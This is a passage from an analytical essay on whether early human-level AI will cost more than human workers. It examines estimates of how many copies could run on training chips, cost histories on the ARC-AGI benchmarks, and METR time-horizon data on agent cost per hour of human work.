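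The evidence from recent models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's run on the ARC-AGI-3 games fits the argument, since Astra used fewer moves than typical players but probably cost several times more than paying people to play. But Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, needed about 5 million tokens for a score on hard mathematics problems that had taken a smaller OpenAI model 43 million eight months earlier, so GPT-5.2 improved in some way other than thinking for longer. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 also don't match Ord's original scenario, where most of the growth in computing goes into serving users. According to the Tom's Hardware article on Anthropic's filing, most of the company's computing went to research and development, although that can include inference used during training.

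None of this settles the matter, partly because Ord expected appreciable slowing only from 2027, and partly because companies rarely reveal how much of a new model's improvement came from each kind of computing. A more direct test would compare successive models on the same tasks at the same spending relative to human pay. If the newer model is clearly better, its developer has found gains that do not bring AI closer to the price of a person. If it is better only when it spends more, Ord's argument applies. Ord tried to measure something close to this in his study of cost per hour of human work.

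## The argument that it will be cheaper than people from the start

The opposing argument is that the developer will still have its chips when training ends and can use them to run a very large number of copies of the model at once. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working together for months, whereas running one copy takes only a tiny part of their capacity. Each copy therefore costs only its share of the chips' rent.

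Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, made this argument in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wrote that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing it took to build it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Dario Amodei used the same reasoning in 2024 to estimate that there could be millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The owner of such a large and cheap workforce could outbid almost anyone for more chips, because few other uses of a chip would earn as much.

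### From a training cluster to an hourly cost

The calculation has two steps:

copies = tokens the chips produce per second / tokens one worker needs per second

hourly cost of a copy = hourly rent of the chips / copies

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips that trained it. He put its training at 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, so the chips did about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. He estimated that the model had about 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 10¹² operations, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens per second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens per second, a generous figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks, which gives 300,000 copies.

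To estimate a cost, suppose a developer trains a larger model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for four months. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, says OpenAI probably did a run of about this size in 2024. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it averages 30% of that, the cluster does 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and the run takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times Davidson's figure for GPT-4. If that tenfold increase is split evenly between a larger model and more text, as is usual, each token takes 3.2 times as many operations as a GPT-4 token.

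The cluster can then produce about 9.5 million tokens per second, enough for 950,000 copies. Dean's estimates of OpenAI's spending and chips in 2024 imply a cost of about $2.50 per H100 per hour. At that price, the cluster costs $250,000 an hour, or about 26 cents per copy. An engineer paid $120 an hour costs about 455 times as much, not counting the cost of the AI's failures and of reviewing its work.

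The number of copies is so high because of how much computing goes into training. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as producing one, because the developer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. So chips that trained a model on ten trillion tokens in 115 days can produce about thirty trillion tokens in the next 115 days, however large the model is. Ten trillion is a typical figure for a GPT-4-level model, according to Ord's essay for Forethought. A person reading without a break would need about 60,000 years to read ten trillion tokens.

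Larger training runs allow more copies to run but also make each copy more expensive. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times more parameters and train on ten times more text, and so need 100 times more computing to train. The training cluster would grow 100-fold while the computing needed per token grew tenfold, so ten times as many copies could run, giving 3 million copies after one generation and 30 million after two. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a copy would cost about 8 cents an hour at GPT-4's size, 83 cents a generation later and $8.30 after two, which is still far below an engineer's pay.

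Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected better methods to offset the growth in model size, keeping the cost per token roughly flat. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost less to use by 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

### Why the published estimates differ

The published figures range from hundreds of thousands of copies to hundreds of millions, but they count different things on different sets of chips.

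Dean expects the leading AI company to use 6% of its computing at the end of 2027 to run AI researchers. His summary gives about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed and producing 500 words per second. His detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is about two fifths as much text in total. Davidson counts 10 tokens per second as one worker, and at that rate the table's total is equivalent to about 26 million workers.

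Epoch AI estimated how many agents all the world's chips could run, not just one company's. Its method, summarized in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The researchers converted the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could serve. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the result as 33–171 million agents running at once on leading models. Running 168 hours a week, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

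| Estimate | Computing used | Number of copies | Speed of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for GPT-4 | The training cluster | 300,000 | About human |
| Amodei, for about 2027 | The training cluster | Millions | 10 to 100 times human |
| Dean, for the end of 2027 | 6% of one company's chips | 600,000 to 1 million | 43 to 50 times human |
| Li and Bye, for chips shipped 2025–27 | All AI chips made with the available memory | 33 to 171 million | That of current agents |
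| Karnofsky, for the first human-level AI | As much computing as its training took | Several hundred million, for a year | About human |

Much of the spread disappears if each fast copy is counted as several workers. Amodei's millions of copies would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people if they were as fast as he expects. But running copies faster reduces the total amount of text the same chips can produce. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialized chips he expects in 2027 could serve 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The faster arrangement would produce only about a fifteenth as much text.

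Karnofsky's figure is also high because it depends on human-level AI needing an enormous training run. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. At that rate, running 300 million copies for a year would take about 10³¹ operations, over 300,000 times Davidson's figure for training GPT-4. Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI progress gives a more extreme example, in which training takes 10³⁶ operations and the same amount of computing could run 3 trillion copies for a year.

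The harder human-level AI is to train, the more copies of it developers can run on the training chips afterwards. If they instead reach human level with a modest training run and a lot of inference, they have fewer chips to run copies on, and each copy needs more of them.

### How much computing one worker needs

The number of chips is the more reliable part of the calculation. Dean projected in April 2025 that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by processing power relative to an H100) by the end of that year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the total at over 15 million in January 2026. The computing that one worker needs is much less certain, and Epoch's estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 depending on the model. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the same memory could support 30–60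 million agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An allowance of 10 tokens per second comes to 36,000 tokens for each hour of human work. Long reasoning can stay within this allowance if the task is large. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens on a job that takes a person eight hours uses less than its allowance of 288,000, which illustrates Greenblatt's point that larger tasks use more computing. But if a person needs five minutes for one of Chollet's puzzles, the allowance is only 3,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on one puzzle, or 46 times that allowance, while Gemini 3 Pro used about a thirtieth of the allowance on the same puzzle.

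Counting operations also leaves out the memory needed to store the text that agents keep rereading. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, in which over 85% of agents' tokens came from stored prompts. Reusing stored text takes far less computing than processing it again, but the text still occupies memory that other copies could use. Dean assumes each copy holds 20,000 tokens on average, while Epoch's index of chip performance uses a workload of 262,000 stored tokens per request, according to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). With that much text per copy, one of Dean's chips would hold about 34 copies instead of 440, unless the model stored its history more compactly.

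Newer chips have eased this limit. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve agents grew almost twice as fast as its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. But even estimates that account for memory can be too high. The Russian article reports that in a test with the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput Epoch had modelled.

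Prices suggest that leading agents already need much more computing than the worked example allows. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If that range refers to the 30–60 million Fable 5 agents, customers would pay about $50 per agent-hour. If it refers to the full range of 33–171 million agents, they would pay between $18 and $45. At Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026, $50 suggests a cost of about $7, or 28 times the 26 cents in the example. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain gives a similar cost. If each worker needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 100,000 chips can run only 30,000 copies, at about $8 an hour per copy.

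However, an agent-hour is not the same as an hour of human work. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people but the quality of their work varies. Stewart reports that, according to a new Epoch test, leading models cannot yet automate AI research and development. Ord's estimates of GPT-5's cost, which reached roughly an engineer's rate, are based on how long the job takes a person, not how long it takes the agent.

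### How much extra inference the argument can survive

Ord points out that using 100 times more inference per task cuts the number of tasks a new model can do at once to 1%. Applied to the example, extra inference has these effects:

| Inference per hour of work, relative to the example | Copies on the 100,000 chips | Cost per hour of work | Human-cost ratio, engineer at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | $0.26 | 0.002 |
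| 10 | 95,000 | $2.60 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9,500 | $26 | 0.2 |
| 455 | 2,100 | $120 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 950 | $260 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 95 | $2,600 | 22 |

The AI stays cheaper than the engineer until it needs 455 times as much inference. This limit is proportional to the wage, the number of copies per chip and the success rate, and inversely proportional to the chip's rent. Dean's projections for 2026 imply a rent of about 86 cents per chip-hour, which would raise the limit to about 1,300. At the original rent, the limit would fall to about 150 if the chips averaged 10% of their rated speed instead of 30%. If, in addition, the AI replaced a clerk paid $30 an hour rather than the engineer, and half its attempts failed, the limit would fall to 19. Chips that sit idle at night and on weekends lower it further because the rent is still due.

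A tenfold increase in inference would therefore leave AI cheaper than people on all these assumptions, although the cost of checking the work could change the result. A hundredfold increase would leave it cheaper than engineers but not always cheaper than clerks. A 10,000-fold increase, as in o3's demonstration, would make it more expensive than either. Davidson allowed for an early period of expensive AI in his 2023 report. He wrote that developers would be able to do every task with a huge amount of computing before AI became cheap to run, and that the AI workforce would at first be smaller than the human one.

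As the amount of inference needed rises, the workforce would stop being large before it stopped being cheap. With 100 times more inference, the 9,500 copies would work as many hours as about 40,000 full-time employees. Even if the owner could rent all 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, it could run only about 1.4 million copies, equivalent to 6 million full-time employees. By comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States alone. The owner also could not expand the workforce as fast as its profits allowed, because the world's AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

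## How the cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles changed after o3

The most common example in this debate is OpenAI's o3, which in December 2024 solved most of a set of ARC-AGI puzzles that had been very hard for earlier models. The estimated cost was thousands of dollars per puzzle, while the testers had paid people about $5 for the same work. Fourteen months later, another model solved nearly all the puzzles for about 50 cents each. These prices can be used to argue that human-level AI will be expensive at first, and that the expensive period will be brief. However, ARC Prize has changed its estimate of the o3 price twice.

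### The puzzles and the first test

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's test, has 1,000 puzzles. Each one shows a few example pairs of grids, typically three, in which the second grid follows from the first by a rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and counting. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on that year's competition, the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate set of 100 puzzles. It calls this set semi-private because it does not publish the puzzles but has to send them to the companies' servers.

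On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize and OpenAI presented results for a preview version of o3, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes in full. OpenAI asked for tests at two settings, one with 6 attempts at each puzzle and one with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing.

| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
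| Tokens used in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, ARC Prize's latest estimate | $26 | $4,560 |
| Cost relative to the $5 fee for a person | 5 | 912 |

Spreading the cost of o3's failures over the puzzles it solved raises the human-cost ratio to about 7 at the low setting and 1,040 at the high one. Even these ratios may be too low. Ord (2025) wrote in a Twitter thread the following April that his ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes each. At that speed, a $5 fee works out to $75 an hour, so ARC Prize could probably have found cheaper solvers.

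o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so all the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning. The high setting solved only about 12 more puzzles and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle. Ord calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at this setting, nearly as many as are in the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

ARC Prize argued that the result did not come from brute force alone, since no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to these scores. It also said that o3 was not yet economical, but that readers should expect such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

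### Three estimates for the same run

The estimated cost of o3's test has moved up and down by a factor of about ten, although the token count stayed the same. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the tokens by a price per token, which it had to take from other OpenAI models.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | $3,000 to $3,400 |
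| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first two prices per token follow from the cost estimates and the token counts. Sherwood News reported that the estimate rose from about $3,400 per puzzle to as much as $30,000. It rose because ARC Prize used the price of o1-pro until it knew the price of o3. OpenAI was charging ten times more for o1-pro, an older and weaker model, than ARC Prize had assumed for o3. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI product, but it has not updated every figure. Its cost for the low setting on 400 public puzzles is still $167 per puzzle, which matches the o1-pro price. At o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, it would be about $22.

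Nobody outside OpenAI knew the cost. OpenAI never sold the preview, so it had no price, and Sherwood News reported that the company had not released its computing costs. ARC Prize could count the tokens, but it did not know how large the model was, so it did not know how much computing each token took. A price also includes any profit the seller adds. If the price of a "pro" model covers extra attempts that users never see, applying that price to a token count that already includes every attempt counts some of the work twice.

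Ord remarked that many people had told him o3's cost would quickly come down, but it had instead gone up tenfold. On ARC Prize's revised chart, o3 was barely above the trend of the older o1 models, and he said he was less impressed by the step from o1 to o3 than before. His argument is much weaker at the December 2025 price, which moved o3's low setting most of the way back to where it started.

Ord's other doubt, which applies whatever the price, is that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300 of them. The puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize never tested a version without it, so it is unclear how much of the score came from that training.

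The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different system from the one behind the December scores, which customers could not buy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that OpenAI told ARC Prize the released model was smaller, had a different architecture, used less computing and had no direct training on ARC puzzles. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it failed to complete many of the puzzles, and ARC Prize left those partial results off its leaderboard.

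### How far the cost of a similar score fell

Later models reached similar scores for much less money. The table shows their results on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and the cost per puzzle attempted, whether or not the model solved it.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Relative to the $5 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
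| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 | 5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 | 0.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 0.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | about $44 | 9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 2.3 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 0.1 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89% | $0.02 | 0.004 |

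In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in December 2025, ARC Prize compared the $4,500 cost of a year earlier with GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 and called the difference a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* repeated the figure.

The arithmetic is right, and it fits the definition of fixed-capability cost, since in December 2024 no general AI model had reached 87.5% for less. But the comparison starts from the least efficient setting that ARC Prize tested, so the decline mostly reflects how wasteful that setting was. Measured from the low setting, GPT-5.2 Pro was only about 2.3 times cheaper, though it also scored 15 points higher. ARC Prize tested nothing between 6 and 1,024 attempts. If o3's score rose by the same amount with each doubling of attempts, it would have reached 85% for about $1,500 a puzzle, and two thirds of the $4,560 would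 have bought only the last 2.5 points.

Even then, high scores did not require such spending. ARC Prize said in its o3 post that a large combination of cheap programs from its competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, could score 81% on the private puzzles. People had built those programs only for these puzzles, so they were not a cheap substitute for o3 on other tasks.

The 390-fold figure also depends on which of ARC Prize's price estimates for o3 is used. The decline would be about 290-fold with the original estimate of $3,400 and about 2,600-fold with the March 2025 estimate.

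A fairer comparison tracks the cost of scoring about 75%, starting from o3's $26 setting. Gemini 3 Pro reached that score in November 2025 for $0.49 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The cost therefore fell slightly more than 50-fold in eleven months. This figure also depends on the price used for o3. The decline would be about 40-fold with the original estimate of $20, and about 400-fold with the $200 used in the addendum, which was written before the last re-pricing. GPT-5 had come fairly close to this level in the summer, scoring 65.7% for $0.51, as The Decoder reported.

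The cost per solved puzzle fell even when token prices did not. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 at $2 per million input tokens, the same price as Gemini 3 Pro, according to Intelligibberish's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Performance, Retakes Benchmark Crown* (2026). It solved 98% of the puzzles at $0.52 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That was 23 percentage points more than Gemini 3 Pro had solved three months earlier, for about the same money.

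The cheapest comparable run came from a Chinese developer. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a score of 89% at $0.02 a puzzle, 1/250 of the fee for a person. Compared with o3's $4,560, that would be a decline of more than 200,000-fold in 19 months. This ratio is very rough because the price is rounded to the nearest cent, and, like the 390-fold figure, it uses a starting price that makes the decline look larger.

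These dates show the affordability gap for the puzzles. At a score of about 75%, AI became cheaper than the $5 fee within eleven months of the o3 test. At 87.5%, GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice the fee twelve months after the test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost a tenth of the fee two months later.

The gap may be shorter than it would be for work that nobody had targeted. ARC-AGI-1's format has been public since 2019, and four leading developers reported their scores when they released models in 2025, so they had a reason to improve on the test. Chollet and colleagues add that reasoning models' performance still depends on how well their training covers a subject, which has contaminated the test in new ways. Some of the fall in cost could therefore come from the models' familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

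### The harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a second set of puzzles in early 2025, with the same format but more complex rules. The released o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats scores below 5% as noise. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the human panel scored 100% at a cost of $17 a puzzle.

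On this test too, a high score was first reached by paying for many attempts, and a better model then matched it for much less. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle. The company Poetiq built a harness that made the same model refine its answers repeatedly, which raised the score to 54% and the cost 38-fold, to $31. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% for $1.90. Land's own system, which runs several kinds of search and has a model judge the results, reached 72.9% for $38.99, more than twice the cost of the human panel. It had the highest verified score when he wrote, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 77% for $0.96. By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 was scoring 61.4% for $0.04.

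The new puzzles had been public for less than a year when Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Land's system, so years of practice on the same questions cannot explain the decline in cost, though familiarity with the format still could.

### GPT-6 Astra and the games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is the most recent case of AI matching people at a higher cost. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, and its run at maximum reasoning effort cost close to $20,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 in its Provider Adapter harness.

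The totals cover a set of semi-private games, which number 55 according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Dividing the totals by 55 gives the cost per game, which can be compared with the roughly $12.78 that ARC Prize paid a person for each game attempted.

| Astra run | Score | Total cost | Cost per game | Relative to $12.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 | 37 |
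| Provider Adapter harness, high effort | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 | 27 |
| Provider Adapter harness, maximum effort | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 | 25 |

Astra completed nearly everything in the Provider Adapter harness, so the fairer human cost to compare is the $17.78 for a completed game, which lowers the ratio for the 99.9% run to about 19. People who fail also have to be paid, so if only half of the players who tried a game finished it, each completed game would have cost ARC Prize about $30.56, and the ratio would be about 11.

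The scores combine completed levels with the number of moves, so they are not the share of games solved. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. A score of 62.7% could come from unfinished levels, extra moves or both.

In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down and, according to The Decoder, loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which also condense long conversations. OpenAI had already argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

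At the same high reasoning effort, the change of harness, the software around the model, raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the run from $40,705 to $18,817. The model and its token prices stayed the same. Differences in harness also make it easy to compare models incorrectly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The comparable scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

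More reasoning usually made Astra's runs cheaper, whereas it made o3's more expensive. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with no reasoning, compared with $26,098 and 62.7% at maximum effort. A likely explanation is that a model that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request. In a long task, the savings from taking fewer steps can exceed the cost of more reasoning at each step.

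### Runs since September 2026

Several newer models have matched Astra's score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November, it lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list omits costs and the harness used for each score. It includes GPT-6 at 99.95%, so some of the runs evidently used the developers' own features.

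Token prices allow a rough estimate of what the newer OpenAI runs might have cost. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are 20% lower than its predecessor's for input and output, and 60% lower for input the system has already stored. If Astra used the same tokens as its predecessor did in the $18,817 run, its run would cost between $7,500 and $15,100, or 8 to 15 times the fee for completed games. Astra may need fewer tokens, since OpenAI says it produced 22% fewer output tokens on the company's own test of professional work.

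GPT-6.1 Sol could come much closer to matching the cost of a person. Its tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and a tenth as much for stored input. If Sol used as many tokens as Astra, a run would cost about $1,900 to $3,800, or $34 to $68 a game, which is two to four times what a person costs. Sol is a smaller product and may need more tokens, which would raise the cost.

The cheapest models still do poorly on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on the games. ARC Prize's Kaggle competition limits entrants to one graphics chip for nine hours, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports an official score of 16.53 under those rules. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour and the hidden set has 55 games, the number *Schema* (2026) gives for the private competition set, a nine-hour run costs about 40 cents a game.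 That is about a thirtieth of what ARC Prize paid a person to try one, but the system still plays far worse than people do.

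## Whether AI agents are getting more expensive per hour of human work

If the cost of AI agents, as a share of a person's pay for the same work, rises as they master longer tasks, the first human-level AI will probably be expensive. If that share stays the same, bills are rising only because the tasks are longer. Most of the data on this question come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times hired professionals on most of them.

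Time horizons leave out cost. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets the model keep spending until extra spending no longer helps. In his December 2025 study, Ord therefore asked how much agents cost per hour of human work. A model that spends $30 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $15 an hour, however long the model takes. He had reason to suspect that this hourly cost was rising. Over seven years, he wrote, the leading models had grown 4,000-fold in size, and the tokens they produced per task had grown about 100,000-fold.

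### Ord's reading of METR's chart

When METR tested GPT-5, it published a chart of several models' time horizons at different levels of spending. Both axes are logarithmic. The line for people rises steadily, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each model's curve rises and then flattens, because beyond some point spending more hardly increases the length of the tasks it can do.

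Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart. Because the axes are logarithmic, these lines all have a slope of 1, and lines further to the left represent cheaper work. For each model he found the cheapest line that touches its curve and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". Doubling the budget more than doubles the length of task the model can do before that point, and less than doubles it afterwards. He also marked a "saturation point", where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more money buys only a 1% increase in task length. He says the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

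The table gives the hourly costs he read from the chart. The last column divides each cost by $120, the chart's hourly cost for a software engineer, and then by 0.5, because a model at its time horizon fails half the time. This calculation leaves out the cost of checking the model's work.

| Model and point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work | Human-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.007 |
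| Grok 4, start of the plateau | $13 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.22 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 2 |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 5.8 |

Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that cannot keep rising, and the longest tasks agents can do affordably will fall further behind the longest they can do regardless of cost.

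He acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and some curves jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out. OpenAI's reasoning models also look far more expensive than other companies' models, but METR had estimated their prices from those of o1. The gap is smaller on a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, as one would expect if the estimated prices were too high.

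Ord also compared cost with time horizon, not release date, and in his figures newer models are not always more expensive. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and could do longer tasks, but cost about a third as much per hour near the top of its range. Grok 4, from July 2025, had the same $0.40 sweet spot as Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024.

A deeper problem is that the chart's dollar figures are spending limits, not the costs of typical tasks. The chart shows the horizon a model would have if METR cut it off at a given budget. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's results on tasks of every length. Suppose that raising the limit from $10 to $40 lets an agent finish a few eight-hour tasks that used to exceed its budget. This might raise the fitted horizon from 1.8 hours to 2. Dividing $40 by 2 then gives a cost of $20 an hour, even if the agent finishes most two-hour tasks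 for $3. The error is largest on the plateau, where the table's highest figures come from.

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that METR limited recent models to about 8 million tokens per task. He thought that, on the longer tasks, this cost at least ten times less than paying a person with the right skills, though he did not have exact numbers. He expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra computing.

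### Longer tasks and costlier hours

Greenblatt suggested separating the two reasons why bills rise by plotting the time horizon against spending as a share of the human cost, instead of against dollars. He expects each model to have a range in which its cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's does. In this range, the model's cost stays at the same share of the human cost, so the curve is almost vertical. At some length the model begins to struggle, and the curve bends to the right because each further gain in time horizon takes a larger share of the human cost.

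Suppose one model can do two-hour tasks at 3% of the human cost and eight-hour tasks at 100%. Its successor might do eight-hour tasks at 3%, and the developer could repeat this gain many times without the cost rising toward a person's. Alternatively, the successor might still do only two-hour tasks at 3% but do 16-hour tasks at 100%. That kind of gain worries Ord, since it would help only buyers willing to pay as much as a person would cost.

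Greenblatt thought most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but that some advances, such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably came from using much more computing relative to the human cost. He also expects fields where answers are easy to check to have a long middle range in which doubling the time horizon might take eight times the spending. Each doubling would then quadruple the AI's cost as a share of the human cost, and a model that started at 3% would pass 100% after three doublings.

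In a February 2026 discussion with Greenblatt, Ord pointed out two ways in which METR's real curves differ from Greenblatt's hypothetical ones. The early part is steeper than Greenblatt assumed. In some models the horizon grows with roughly the fifth power of spending, so 10% more money buys a horizon about 60% longer. Ord thought this strengthened the case for treating the early range separately. But the curves of successive OpenAI models also cross, and o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 on small budgets, so a newer model is not necessarily better at every budget.

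Greenblatt replied that METR's curves don't show the best result a model could achieve at each level of spending. An agent that expects to spend $50 may plan its work accordingly and have made little progress when METR measures it at $5. If it had known it had only $5, it might have taken a more direct route. Ord agreed that this was a good point.

To settle the question, testers would need to run successive models on the same tasks at several budgets, telling the agent its budget and tuning its harness to it. They would also need to record what each run cost, including failed runs, and what people charge for the same tasks. They could then compare how fast the horizon grows at 3% of the human cost and at 100%. Greenblatt is right if the two grow at the same rate, and Ord is right if the horizon at 3% stalls while the horizon at 100% keeps growing.

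### How failed attempts add up on long tasks

An agent could become more expensive on longer tasks even if each attempt cost a fixed share of a person's pay, because it would fail more often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake in any one of them ruined the result. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

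chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task in hours of human work and h is the half-life, which equals the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, but he did not know whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

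A buyer who retries until the agent succeeds needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If each attempt costs a fraction r of what a person would charge for the task, then

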